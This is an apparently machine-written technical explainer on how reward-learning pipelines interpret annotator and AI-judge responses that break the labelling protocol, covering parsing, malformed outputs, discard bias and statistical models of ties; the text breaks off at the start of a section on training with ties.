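# Interpreting annotator feedback that does not follow the labelling protocol

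## What reward learning expects from an annotator, and what comes back

Reward learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, there is no formula for a tactful reply, but most people can tell a better one from a worse one. Annotators usually give these judgements on a form with fixed answers, and some of their responses don't fit it. An annotator might tick both boxes, write in the margin, or use the scale to express something its designers didn't plan for. Somebody has to decide what such a response meant before it can be used for training.

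*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits reward learning into two steps: learning a function from the user's feedback that captures what the user wants, then training a system to score well on that function. The function is the reward model, and the number it gives to a piece of behaviour is the reward.

The feedback consists mostly of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The method for language models is similar. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three steps: train a model that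 can follow a user's questions, collect preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) so that its outputs receive more reward.

Whoever does the comparing is the annotator. That is a person unless the text says "AI judge", meaning a language model that gives feedback in a person's place. AI judges now supply a good deal of this feedback, although, as Lambert notes, outsiders do not know how the latest models balance the two sources. The protocol is the set of rules that say which answers an annotator may give and what each one means. The response is everything the annotator sends back for one item: marks, text, or nothing. (Many papers use "response" for the text the AI wrote. That text is the output.)

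### From ticks to rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When responses A and B have equal rewards, the model gives a probability of 0.5 that the annotator will choose A. That probability rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice.

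Suppose the model currently scores A higher than B by 1. A tick for A then carries a penalty of 0.31, and a tick for B carries 1.31. Each tick moves the gap with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gives the recorded choice, so a tick for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, while a tick for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. If A is better, a mistaken tick for B therefore moves the gap with nearly three times the force of a correct tick for A.

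Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, because people err at a steady rate even when the difference is obvious. The model then never gives a choice a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. This limits the effect of occasional random errors but does little against errors that are all biased in the same direction.

Adding the same constant c to both rewards does not change the formula's predictions, because (rA + c) − (rB + c) = rA − rB. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as 102 and 101, or −98 and −99. Comparisons therefore determine the difference between two outputs' rewards but not their overall level, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero. An annotator who wants to report that both outputs are terrible is describing their overall level, which a comparison model cannot record.

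Reward learning makes no provision for an answer that the form did not offer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes almost every kind of feedback as a choice from a set. The question determines which labels are possible, and the model gives each one a probability. A malformed response, meaning one that fits none of the permitted answers, gets no probability.

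### The mark, the message and the preference

A tick in box A is better treated as three facts than as one: the mark on the form, the message the annotator meant to convey by it, and the judgement of the outputs, if any, behind that message. The standard pipeline infers the preference directly from the mark, so it takes a tick in A to mean that the annotator prefers A.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat feedback as a measurement taken through an interface, which somebody must then translate into a form that can update a reward model. This separates the annotator's mark from what it stands for. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the pipeline assumes both that a preference exists and that the task captures it. They argue that researchers have spent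 far more effort on combining answers than on checking either assumption.

Any one of the three can fail on its own. Only the mark fails when an annotator thinks the outputs are equally good, wants to say so, and ticks both boxes on a form that allows one tick.

Only the message fails when a tick is valid and reflects a real opinion, but the person means something different by it from what the protocol defines. *Understanding patient activation and adherence to nebuliser treatment*, an interview study of people with cystic fibrosis, reports an example. A participant chose "disagree" for the item "I know what treatments are available for my health problems" because some treatments exist in the United States and not in Britain, or the other way round. That is a sensible answer to a different question, but nobody could tell this from the form alone. Annotators can do the same with a word like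 "helpful", which, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, one person may take as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

Sometimes only the preference is missing. The annotator ticks a permitted box and understands what the tick means, but has no view. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a routine greeting, which the annotator must rate even though it offers little to prefer. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

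An annotator's response is off-protocol if it means something other than what the protocol assumes, even if it is formatted correctly. A reading is a hypothesis about what the annotator meant.

### Six returns from one form

An example form shows two outputs, with a box for A, a box for B and a comment line. Annotators are told to tick the better output. Some batches replace the two boxes with a common layout, a row of five boxes numbered from 1 (A much better) to 5 (B much better). In this example, annotators return six forms.

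1. The annotator has ticked both boxes. The mark failed. The message may be that the outputs are equally good, or that both are acceptable, or the person may have ticked A, changed their mind, ticked B and forgotten to erase the first tick. In that last case there is a clear preference for B, and only the order of the ticks would reveal it.

2. The annotator has ticked nothing and written nothing. There is no mark, and there may be no message either. A person might be declining to judge, or finding the two outputs impossible to compare, or might have turned two pages at once. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that people sometimes opt out when a task presents them with too many choices. Whether a preference exists is anyone's guess.

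3. The annotator has left the boxes empty and written "neither" on the comment line. The mark failed, and the message got through in part. "Neither is better" is a statement about the gap between the outputs, which Bradley-Terry can use. "Neither is any good" is a statement about their level, which it cannot.

4. The annotator has ticked A and written "B is more accurate and easier to follow". Here the mark is fine and the message contradicts itself. The tick may be a slip, or the comment may have the letters swapped. It is also possible that the person likes A better for some reason they did not mention and is giving B its due. Software that reads only the boxes will record a full-strength vote for A and raise no alarm.

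5. On the five-box version, the annotator has ticked nothing and written a 7 beside the row. The mark failed. Perhaps the person thinks B is so much better that 5 will not do. Perhaps they came from a project with an eight-point scale, which Lambert reports from early work on language models, and where 7 is a strong vote for B. Or the 7 is a hastily written 1. Cutting the number down to 5 suits two of these readings and turns the third one upside down.

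6. On the same version, the annotator has ticked 2. The protocol takes this as a mild preference for A. This person, though, assumed that high numbers were good news for A, and meant that B was better. The mark is valid and the preference is real. Only the message failed.

The sixth return is plausible. *How well do participants understand the questions asked* reports that when researchers talked people through a health survey, some felt that a 0–100 scale had reversed since the previous task, and eleven tried to move end points that the designers had fixed. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* describes a related slip, in which a respondent overlooks the "not" in a question. Both works concern questionnaires, so they show that people do this, but not how often annotators of AI outputs do.

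A 2 from someone who read the scale backwards looks identical to a 2 from someone who mildly prefers A, so nobody can detect the error by looking at the answer. Comparing that one answer with other people's helps only a little, because honest annotators often disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which screened labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose that one annotator in fifty reads the scale backwards and agrees with colleagues 27% of the time, while the rest agree with colleagues 73% of the time. One disagreement then raises the chance that an annotator is reading the scale backwards from 2% to about 5%. The person's whole record is stronger evidence, since eight disagreements in ten items raise the chance to about 89%, provided the items are independent.

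### What a developer can do

The reward model is trained only on the coded labels, so the coding rule determines what it learns. If the rule codes every double mark as a tie, the model will learn that those outputs are equally good, whether or not the annotators thought so.

The simplest treatment is to discard the response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a real form much like the one above. Annotators chose from a scale running from −3 (first output much better) to 3 (second output much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also declare that neither output was valid, which was coded as −100. Three to five annotators rated each pair, and a single "neither" removed the whole pair. If each annotator chose "neither" 5% of the time, independently, this rule would delete 14% of the pairs with three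 annotators and 23% of those with five. The deleted pairs would hardly be a random sample, since they are the ones where at least one annotator thought both outputs had failed.

Removing doubtful annotations does not necessarily produce better data. Kaufmann and colleagues report that in one summarisation project, leaving out low-confidence comparisons generally did not help the reward model. Discarding all of a person's answers can also change the result substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, though this does not show which verdict was right.

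Another approach is to code feedback by rule. Christiano and colleagues had a rule for each answer on their form. A choice put all the weight on the chosen clip, "equally good" put half on each, and "unable to compare" kept the pair out of the database. Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores that agreed best, rounded the result, and left the pair out of reward model training if it came to 0. So only the first project trained on pairs rated about equal. The two cases differ, though, because "equally good" was one person's explicit judgement, while a 0 could come from some people leaning mildly one way and others mildly the other. Statisticians have also extended Bradley-Terry to treat a tie as a separate outcome. Rules are easy to apply and anyone can check them, but a rule gives every double mark the same meaning.

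A developer can instead model the annotator's intent by assigning a probability to each plausible reading of a response. If a double mark is a tie with probability 0.8 and an unerased correction to B with probability 0.2, the training target for A is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. The 0.8 is hard to estimate because people use praise and scores in ways designers do not expect. Reading too much into a response can also hurt the learner's performance. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work on annotators who answer literally and annotators who answer so as to teach. A learner that wrongly assumed the annotator was teaching always did worse than one that wrongly assumed the annotator was being literal.

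Asking the annotator settles some cases, such as a 7 that might be a 1, but it takes time and the person must still be reachable. It works less well when the problem is with the preference itself, because people often form an opinion only when asked for one, so a follow-up question may create a view the annotator did not already hold.

The remaining option is to change the form by adding a box for ties and another for "both bad", or by printing words beside the numbers so that nobody has to remember which end is which. The printed words help prevent the sixth return without anyone having to spot it first. However, Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey shifts the answers dramatically, so results from before and after a change to the form may not be comparable. Responses already in the database still need one of the other four treatments.

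## Recording and parsing responses

The safe order is to store the raw response, parse it by using fixed rules to turn marks or text into one of the protocol's answers, and then record the outcome as a verdict, a refusal or malformed. A malformed response stays unlabelled until somebody has worked out what it meant. If the database stores only a cleaned-up label, it will be impossible later to discard the response, code it by rule, model what the annotator intended or ask the annotator about it.

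### Keep the raw response

A person's raw response is every click with its time, including clicks the person later undid, and the comment exactly as typed. For an AI judge, it is the full text plus two facts from the model's provider: whether the model finished or hit its length limit, and whether the provider flagged the output as a refusal. The record must also include what the annotator saw: the outputs in their displayed order, the wording of the question and the labels on the scale.

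Many web forms lose some off-protocol feedback before it reaches the database. They usually present the options as radio buttons, so an annotator who would tick both boxes on paper can select only one. A second click clears the first, and the software stores only the final selection.

Suppose three people each click A and then B. The first clicked A by mistake and corrects it within half a second. The second rereads both outputs for a minute and changes their mind. The third thinks the outputs are equally good, tries to tick both, finds that the form won't allow it and gives up. The database records B for all three. With a click log, a researcher could tell the first two apart by timing and at least see that the third had clicked both boxes. Without the log, the data contain no double marks, even though one person tried to make one.

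Keeping the raw text also makes grading mistakes quick to fix. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an AI judge to study how often two small language models abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Generating the conversations took hours, but grading them took only a few minutes and roughly 1,000 judge calls per model. Because they had stored the conversations, regrading them after each fix took only minutes.

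### Three outcomes

A response is a verdict if it maps to exactly one permitted answer, including "tie" if the protocol allows ties. It is a refusal if the annotator declines to judge, and malformed otherwise.

Parsing catches four of the six example forms as malformed: the double tick, the blank, the written "neither" and the 7. The blank may have been meant as a refusal, but nothing on the form shows that. Parsing misses the problems with the tick for A beside a comment praising B and the 2 from the person who had the scale backwards, because both parse as verdicts.

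Refusals need to be coded separately from malformed output because a better parser cannot turn them into verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 AI judges change their verdicts when the instruction is reworded, and reported refusals and malformed output separately. When the task was to pick the passage that better answered a query, a Claude Sonnet judge refused 24.7% of the time and returned malformed output 22.4% of the time. On a task about factual accuracy, the same judge never refused and returned malformed output only 0.8% of the time. A single failure rate for the first task would have been about 47%, and would not have shown that about half of those failures were refusals.

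*R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models divide a limited budget among several problems, distinguishes more types of failure. Its parser returns either an answer or one of three codes, for missing, malformed and unparsable output. If the parser finds an answer but the judge fails or times out, the software records a separate status. These distinctions help with repairs, because a crashed judge has to be called again, while a badly formatted answer may need only a better parsing pattern.

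Rounding a malformed response to the nearest label, for example by storing the handwritten 7 as a 5, is convenient but can distort preference data. Benchmarks often assign a default score to unreadable outputs. *R³-Bench* gives no credit for an answer that its parser cannot read. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scores an unreadable judge verdict as a safety failure, although this never happened in 72,620 outputs. Zero credit is reasonable in an exam, where producing a readable answer is part of the task, but preference data have no equivalent. If the software stores an unreadable response as B, the reward model trains on it with the same weight as a real vote for B.

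### Strict parsers and cascades

A strict parser accepts one format and rejects everything else. A cascade tries a list of patterns, from the most reliable to the loosest. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, used a six-level cascade to read 16 small AI judges, each of which had to decide whether a student's answer was correct. The software looks for the word CORRECT or INCORRECT in these places:

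1. inside a LaTeX box, a formatting command for final answers
2. in bold type
3. after a label such as "verdict:"
4. at the start of the response
5. in a stock sentence such as "the solution is ..."
6. anywhere in the text

The search stops at the first level that matches. If that level has several matches, the search takes the last one, on the assumption that a model's final statement is its real verdict. If no level matches, the verdict is "Undefined".

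By contrast, a strict parser accepts a response only if it contains exactly one verdict, written "Verdict: CORRECT" or "Verdict: INCORRECT", at the very end. The table shows the results of applying both sets of rules by hand to four invented outputs.

| Judge's output | Strict parser | Cascade | Plain reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The student dropped a minus sign. Verdict: INCORRECT" | INCORRECT | INCORRECT | Incorrect |
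| "Verdict: INCORRECT. On a second look, the units do match. Verdict: CORRECT" | Malformed | CORRECT | Correct |
| "The method is sound, but the final figure is not correct." | Malformed | CORRECT | Incorrect |
| "I cannot tell whether this is correct without the diagram." | Malformed | CORRECT | Refusal |

The parsers agree only on the first output. On the second, the last-match rule recovers a verdict that the strict parser misses. The third output reaches the bottom level of the cascade, which distinguishes "correct" from "incorrect" but ignores "not", so it records the opposite of what the judge wrote. The fourth is a refusal, which the cascade records as a pass. The strict parser labels it malformed, which is also wrong, but the refusal can still be found by checking the malformed outputs.

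These outputs were chosen because they are hard to parse, so they don't show how often parsing fails. The cascade found a verdict in more than 99% of responses from most of Laddha and colleagues' judges, and in 94.0% of responses from the weakest, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, when it was limited to ten tokens (short pieces of text). These percentages count every verdict the cascade found, including any that differ from the verdict the judge gave.

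A strict parser can also discard usable verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked twelve AI judges to compare pairs of outputs in seven languages and choose A, B or Tie. In one condition, they requested a single verdict per call and no other text. On average, 74.4% of the judges' outputs followed the format exactly, while a looser parser recovered a verdict from 91.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4 the two figures were 72.9% and 99.8%, so a strict parser would have discarded more than a quarter of its verdicts. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, they were 8.1% and 69.3%. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well follow instructions more closely.

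The looser parser in that study accepts "Response A" as A and parses "A/B/Tie: B" as B. It rejects "B/Tie" and conflicting verdicts, and it never infers a verdict from free text. The same rules would reject the third and fourth outputs in the table.

A reply can mention an answer without giving it. Aamir and Bin Adil give the example of a model that replies, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus." Software that searches the reply for the correct answer, Mars, will find it and record that the model kept its correct answer. When they replaced this text search with an AI judge, 134 of 772 labels changed for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. The measured rate at which the models gave up correct answers rose by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

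*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, covers unclear answers in the judge's instructions. In one example, a model names the right type of software weakness while reasoning but later contradicts itself and never settles on an answer, so the judge records "NONE".

Looser matches are still worth keeping if the record shows where they came from. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what language models know about early literacy, checks each multiple-choice answer against six patterns and sends only the answers that match none of them to an AI judge. Each row records which method produced the verdict, or that none did. In preference data, a developer could use the same column to train the reward model with and without the loosely matched labels and see whether they make a difference.

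### How AI judges fail

The largest failure rate here came from outputs that ended too early. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how often AI judges change their verdicts when asked the identical question again. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged one pair of outputs for each of 80 prompts, ten times in each order. They wrote an explanation and then A, B or tie. About 24% of Gemini's responses failed to parse, compared with about 0% of Claude's.

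The failed responses reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict, whereas a normal explanation on this task takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes their length to a known fault in which a model repeats the same passage until something stops it, and thinks the pilot's settings caused it by restricting the model's reasoning to 128 tokens, the minimum. The 24% therefore applies to one configuration and is weak evidence about Gemini in general. No parser could have recovered these verdicts, because the model never wrote them. A loose cascade might have extracted a stray A or B from the repeated text as the verdict.

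A parser can also fail when no response is malformed. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first graded run, the judge could answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The parsed results were 190 CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED, and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. The software first checked whether a response contained "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT.

The error showed up in the totals but not in the failure rate, because every response had parsed. According to the totals, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly at the first attempt, but the researchers had already read transcripts in which its first answer was wrong. They changed the parser to match whole words and to test for INCORRECT first. They advise looking for impossible totals, such as a count of zero for an outcome known to occur, before trusting any label.

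In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges for scores from 1 to 10. A judge given a scale like that can answer in words, pick a number outside the scale, give a range, or stop before it reaches the score. These failures provide very different amounts of information. "7 to 8" narrows the score to two values, while "Quite good" suggests only the upper half of the scale. An 11 might be enthusiasm or might belong to another scale, like the handwritten 7, and an output that ends before the score may reveal nothing. A parser that treats all four alike loses the information in the range and may invent a score for the others. For example, Laddha and colleagues' score parser, as a last resort, takes the last whole number that fits the scale, which turns "3 or 4" into 4.

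A response can be correctly formatted and still contain no usable verdict. Many pipelines ask the judge for JSON, a text format made of named fields. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), in which AI judges rated the quality of code comments, reports that some judges returned correct JSON with nothing usable in it. The problem was severe for some combinations of model, language and prompt, and minor for others. If software checks only whether the JSON parses, it will count these responses as successes, so it also has to check that the verdict field contains a verdict.

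Many judges have almost none of these problems. In the cybersecurity audit, a second parse of all 486,620 stored judge responses found valid JSON in 100.0% of multiple-choice calls and 99.99% of open-ended ones. The safety stress test had no unreadable verdicts, even though nothing forced the judge to follow the format. Its parser made only small repairs, such as removing formatting marks around the JSON and accepting "classification" as a field name in place of "label". A high failure rate is therefore a reason to look for a fault in the setup before writing more parsing patterns.

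### What discarding costs

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the same two outputs. The software can read 900 of the responses, 500 for A and 400 for B. The other 100 are malformed. Of the annotators who gave them, 20 meant A and 80 meant B, but the developer doesn't know that.

If the developer discards the malformed responses, A's share is 500/900, or 55.6%. The true share is 520/1,000, or 52%. In the Bradley-Terry model, 55.6% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.22 and 52% to a gap of 0.08, so discarding a tenth of the data makes A's lead look almost three times as large as it is.

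The size of the error follows a simple rule:

error = share malformed × (A's share among valid responses − A's share among malformed ones)

Here that is 0.10 × (0.556 − 0.20), or about 3.6 percentage points. Discarding the malformed responses is harmless if they split the same way as the valid ones, but the developer can't check this from the valid responses alone, however many there are.

An analyst can still put limits on A's share. It would be 50% (500/1,000) if all 100 malformed responses meant B, and 60% (600/1,000) if they all meant A. The true share must lie between these limits, even if some of the 100 meant a tie and count as half a vote each. The distance between the limits always equals the share of responses that are malformed, here 10 points.

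These bounds show when parse failures matter. If 10% of responses are malformed, the developer can say that A is at least level with B. If 24% are malformed, as in Ayyagari's pilot, and A wins 60% of the valid responses, A's true share could be anywhere from 45.6% to 69.6%, so the developer can't tell which output is ahead. If only 0.2% are malformed, the gap between the limits is too small to worry about.

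Reading a random sample of the malformed responses narrows the range with little effort. If a person reads 25 of the 100 and finds 5 for A and 20 for B, the estimate for the whole set is 52%, give or take about 1.4 points. This works only if the raw responses still exist and the reader can tell what the annotators meant.

Malformed responses probably differ from valid ones. Mikhailov and colleagues found the most invalid verdicts in Yoruba, at 23–26% under every version of the prompt, against an average of about 10% across languages. Discarding invalid verdicts would leave Yoruba underrepresented in pooled results. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, one Qwen judge returned malformed output 11.4% of the time when checking facts and 0.2% when rating summaries. Failures can also cluster on particular items. In Ayyagari's pilot, 24% of verdicts were missing, but most items kept at least nine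 of their ten, so a minority of items must account for most of the missing verdicts. Ayyagari found nothing that those prompts had in common.

### Forced schemas

A developer can prevent most malformed output from an AI judge by enforcing a schema, a template that lists the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. At each step, the software excludes any token that would break the schema and chooses among the rest.

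After the pilot, Ayyagari required every judge to return an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. A schema limited Gemini's output directly, and the Claude judges had to call a tool with the same fields. Parse failures on the Gemini judge fell from about 24% to about 0%, and in the main study at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark. The software also stopped the study if more than 1% of a run failed to parse.

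It is less clear why this worked so well. A model can still repeat itself inside the explanation field until it reaches the token limit, so the template alone should not have stopped the loops. Ayyagari suggests that the constraint also steers the model away from them. Format restrictions may change a judge's behaviour in other ways, as earlier work cited in the paper found for reasoning tasks. But the free-text pilot showed the same kind of instability in the verdicts as the main study, so the schema did not cause it.

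A response can fit the required schema even when the judge would otherwise have declined to give a verdict. Suppose that, after writing its explanation, a judge with no schema would decline with probability 50%, call a tie with 30%, choose A with 12% and choose B with 8%. If the schema permits only A and B, the software removes the other two options and rescales the probabilities to 60% for A and 40% for B. A judge set to take the most probable answer then always returns A. If the schema also permits "tie", the same judge returns a tie, and if it permits "cannot judge" as well, the judge declines.

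Ayyagari's schema allows a tie but not a refusal. The explanation might still show that the judge could not decide, which is another reason to store the whole output and not just the verdict field. A safer schema allows both, and the developer then has to decide how to treat each in training.

The narrow schema also prevents the developer from calculating bounds on A's share. Suppose the 100 malformed responses in the earlier example were an AI judge's attempts to decline. In free text, the developer could identify those 100 and calculate that A's share might be anywhere between 50% and 60%. A schema that permits only A and B would record them as ordinary votes. The malformed rate would drop to zero, and nobody could tell those votes from the other 900.

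## Coding ties, double marks and skipped items

An annotator who does not pick a winner may still give the developer useful information, either about the outputs ("These are equally good") or about themselves ("I don't read Welsh"). The developer has to decide which training label, if any, to assign in each case.

### Five reasons for not choosing

| What the annotator means | Example | What it implies about the rewards |
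| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Two summaries give the same facts equally clearly | The gap is close to zero |
| Incomparable | One poem is funnier, the other more moving, and neither quality settles it | There may be no single gap to learn |
| Both bad | Two recipes would both make the reader ill | Both rewards are low, and the gap could be anything |
| Cannot judge | The outputs explain tax law to someone who knows none | Nothing |
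| Skip | The annotator presses "skip" and gives no reason | Unknown |

"Equal" and "incomparable" are easy to confuse, but a small improvement to one output can show which applies. If two summaries are equal, correcting a spelling mistake in one should make it slightly better than the other. If an annotator finds a funny poem incomparable with another output, correcting a spelling mistake in the poem still leaves the annotator unable to choose. Two rewards are either equal or one is higher, so a reward model can represent equality but not incomparability. A developer who codes "incomparable" as a tie teaches the model that even the smallest improvement to one output would make it better than the other.

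Forms often use one button for several meanings. On Christiano and colleagues' form, for instance, an annotator could have pressed "unable to compare" because the clips were incomparable, because both were bad, or because the annotator had not understood what the robot was meant to do.

Suppose a form has a single button for "both bad / cannot judge", and ten annotators press it on each of two prompts. On one prompt, both outputs recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. On the other, both outputs are in Welsh, which none of the ten can read. The database holds the same ten entries for both prompts. The developer needs better outputs for the first prompt and a Welsh reader for the second, but can't tell which is which without going back to the outputs.

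Merging "both bad" with "equal" does more harm, because the developer will probably train on the result. Two bad outputs may not be equally bad, since one may be useless and the other dangerous. Suppose 100 annotators press "no preference", 50 because the outputs seem equal and 50 because both seem bad. If asked, 40 of the second group would call A less bad and 10 would choose B. Counting every press as half a vote for each output gives A a share of 50%. The better figure is 65%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.62 instead of zero.

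Lee (2026) reports in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that BigCodeArena, a platform where people compare AI-written programs after running them, keeps "Tie" and "Both Bad" as separate votes. Lee discards both when estimating which model people prefer. Discarding them suits a ranking, and both labels remain in the data.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

Below, d is the reward gap rA − rB and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so the Bradley-Terry model gives σ(d) as the probability that A is preferred to B.

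The simplest way to code ties is to delete them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta did this in one stage of training its Llama 3 language models. Meta kept pairs in which one output was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar outputs.

The usual alternative is the half-vote, a soft label of 0.5. The training penalty for the pair is then

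−0.5 × log σ(d) − 0.5 × log σ(−d)

which is smallest when the rewards are equal. If the model currently puts A ahead by 1, a half-vote narrows the gap with a force of 0.23, compared with 0.73 for a tick for B. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers, has supplied rankings that treated a tie in this way, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

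Counting each tie as half a vote for each model always pulls the result towards 50%. If 20% of votes are ties and A wins 60% of the rest, A's share with half-votes is 0.8 × 60% + 10% = 58%. Lee found the same effect in the Arena data. For the most closely matched tenth of model pairs, the winner's lead over 50% was at most 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped, 10.5 with half-votes, and 9.3 with every tie counted against the model listed first. The paper's main table gives 8.2 points for dropped ties without explaining the difference from 13.3, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

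The same data support the idea that a tie means a small gap. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among those pairs within 10 points of an even split. Deleting ties therefore removes evidence mainly from the comparisons that are hardest to settle.

Whether deleting or splitting ties gives the right reward gap depends on how the annotators who call them would have voted if forced to choose. Suppose A's reward is higher by 1, so that A would get 73.1% of the votes in a forced choice, and 20% of annotators call a tie when they can.

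| Where the ties come from | A | Tie | B | A's share, ties dropped | A's share, half-votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally from A's and B's voters | 63.1% | 20% | 16.9% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| In proportion to each side's votes | 58.5% | 20% | 21.5% | 73.1% | 68.5% |

If people who call a tie really see no difference, a forced choice would split their votes about evenly. Counting each tie as half a vote for each output then recovers the correct gap of 1, while dropping ties inflates it to 1.32. If they lean towards an output but call a tie out of caution, their leanings may split in the same proportion as the other votes. In that case dropping ties gives the correct gap, and half-votes shrink it to 0.78. A developer can find out which case applies by asking a sample of people who called a tie to choose anyway, and an even split would favour half-votes.

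### Giving ties a probability of their own

A developer can also add the tie to the formula as a third outcome. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed that a judge cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α, and calls a tie when the difference seems smaller than that. Their probabilities are

P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

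The model reduces to Bradley-Terry when α = 0. With α = 0.5, two equal outputs tie 24% of the time, which is plausible because closely matched models tied on 21% of votes in the Arena data.

In 1970 Davidson started from a different principle. Offering people a tie should not change the ratio of votes for A to votes for B, which stays at exp(d). His model has a parameter ν that sets how common ties are:

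P(A preferred) = exp(d/2) / Z

P(B preferred) = exp(−d/2) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

where Z = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν, so that the three add up to 1. Some papers write 2ν where this version has ν. The table compares the two models, with ν = 0.65 so that they agree about equal outputs.

| A's lead | Rao-Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 |
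| 1 | 0.62, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.57, 0.22, 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.12, 0.04 |

Davidson's model assumes that ties replace wins for each side in proportion to how often that side would have won, so dropping ties leaves the gap correct. Rao and Kupper's model is closer to assuming that ties replace equal numbers of wins for each side. If people behave as Rao and Kupper described and A's true lead is 1, dropping ties gives a gap of 1.23, and counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 0.94.

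Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove a general version of the half-vote result. They consider annotators who follow the Rao-Kupper model but must pick a winner, and who pick at random when they see a tie. On average, that has the same effect as a half-vote. With θ = exp(α), an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited data learns the gap

d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

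The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small. When A leads by 1, the gap is about 6% too small at α = 0.5. If ties are so common that equal outputs tie half the time (α = 1.10), the learned gap is 0.77, which is 23% too small. The outputs stay in the right order, but the size of the gap still matters because the reinforcement learning step usually balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller gap produces less movement.

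By contrast, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), a different group, argue in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the Rao-Kupper model is unnecessary here. They reason that a football forecaster needs the probability of a draw, but a reward model only has to capture which outputs people tend to prefer. The model's threshold is also one more setting to tune, and a five-level scale would need several. Their case is good when ties are rare, since an error of 6% hardly justifies an extra parameter, but it is weaker when a quarter or more of the responses are ties.

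The models also differ in how much a single tie counts. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, the probability of a tie is proportional to P(A preferred) × P(B preferred), so training on a tie is like training on one vote for each side. Under Davidson's, it is proportional to the square root of that product, which is like half a vote for each. When the model scores A 1 point above B, the gradient from a tie reduces the gap, and its size is 0.44 under Rao-Kupper and 0.18 under Davidson with the table's parameters. A developer who switches from half-votes to Rao-Kupper therefore roughly doubles the influence of every tie.

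Both statistical models use one parameter for all ties. Ameli and colleagues found that this fitted the Arena votes badly, with errors above 10% on tie outcomes. When they let the threshold vary with the pair of language models being compared, the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. So whether people call a tie depends on more than the size of the gap between the two language models. Annotators may well have different thresholds too, though the study did not test this.

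### Training on ties

Researchers have tried these codings in training, but with ties that software or another model had assigned, not ties that people had declared.

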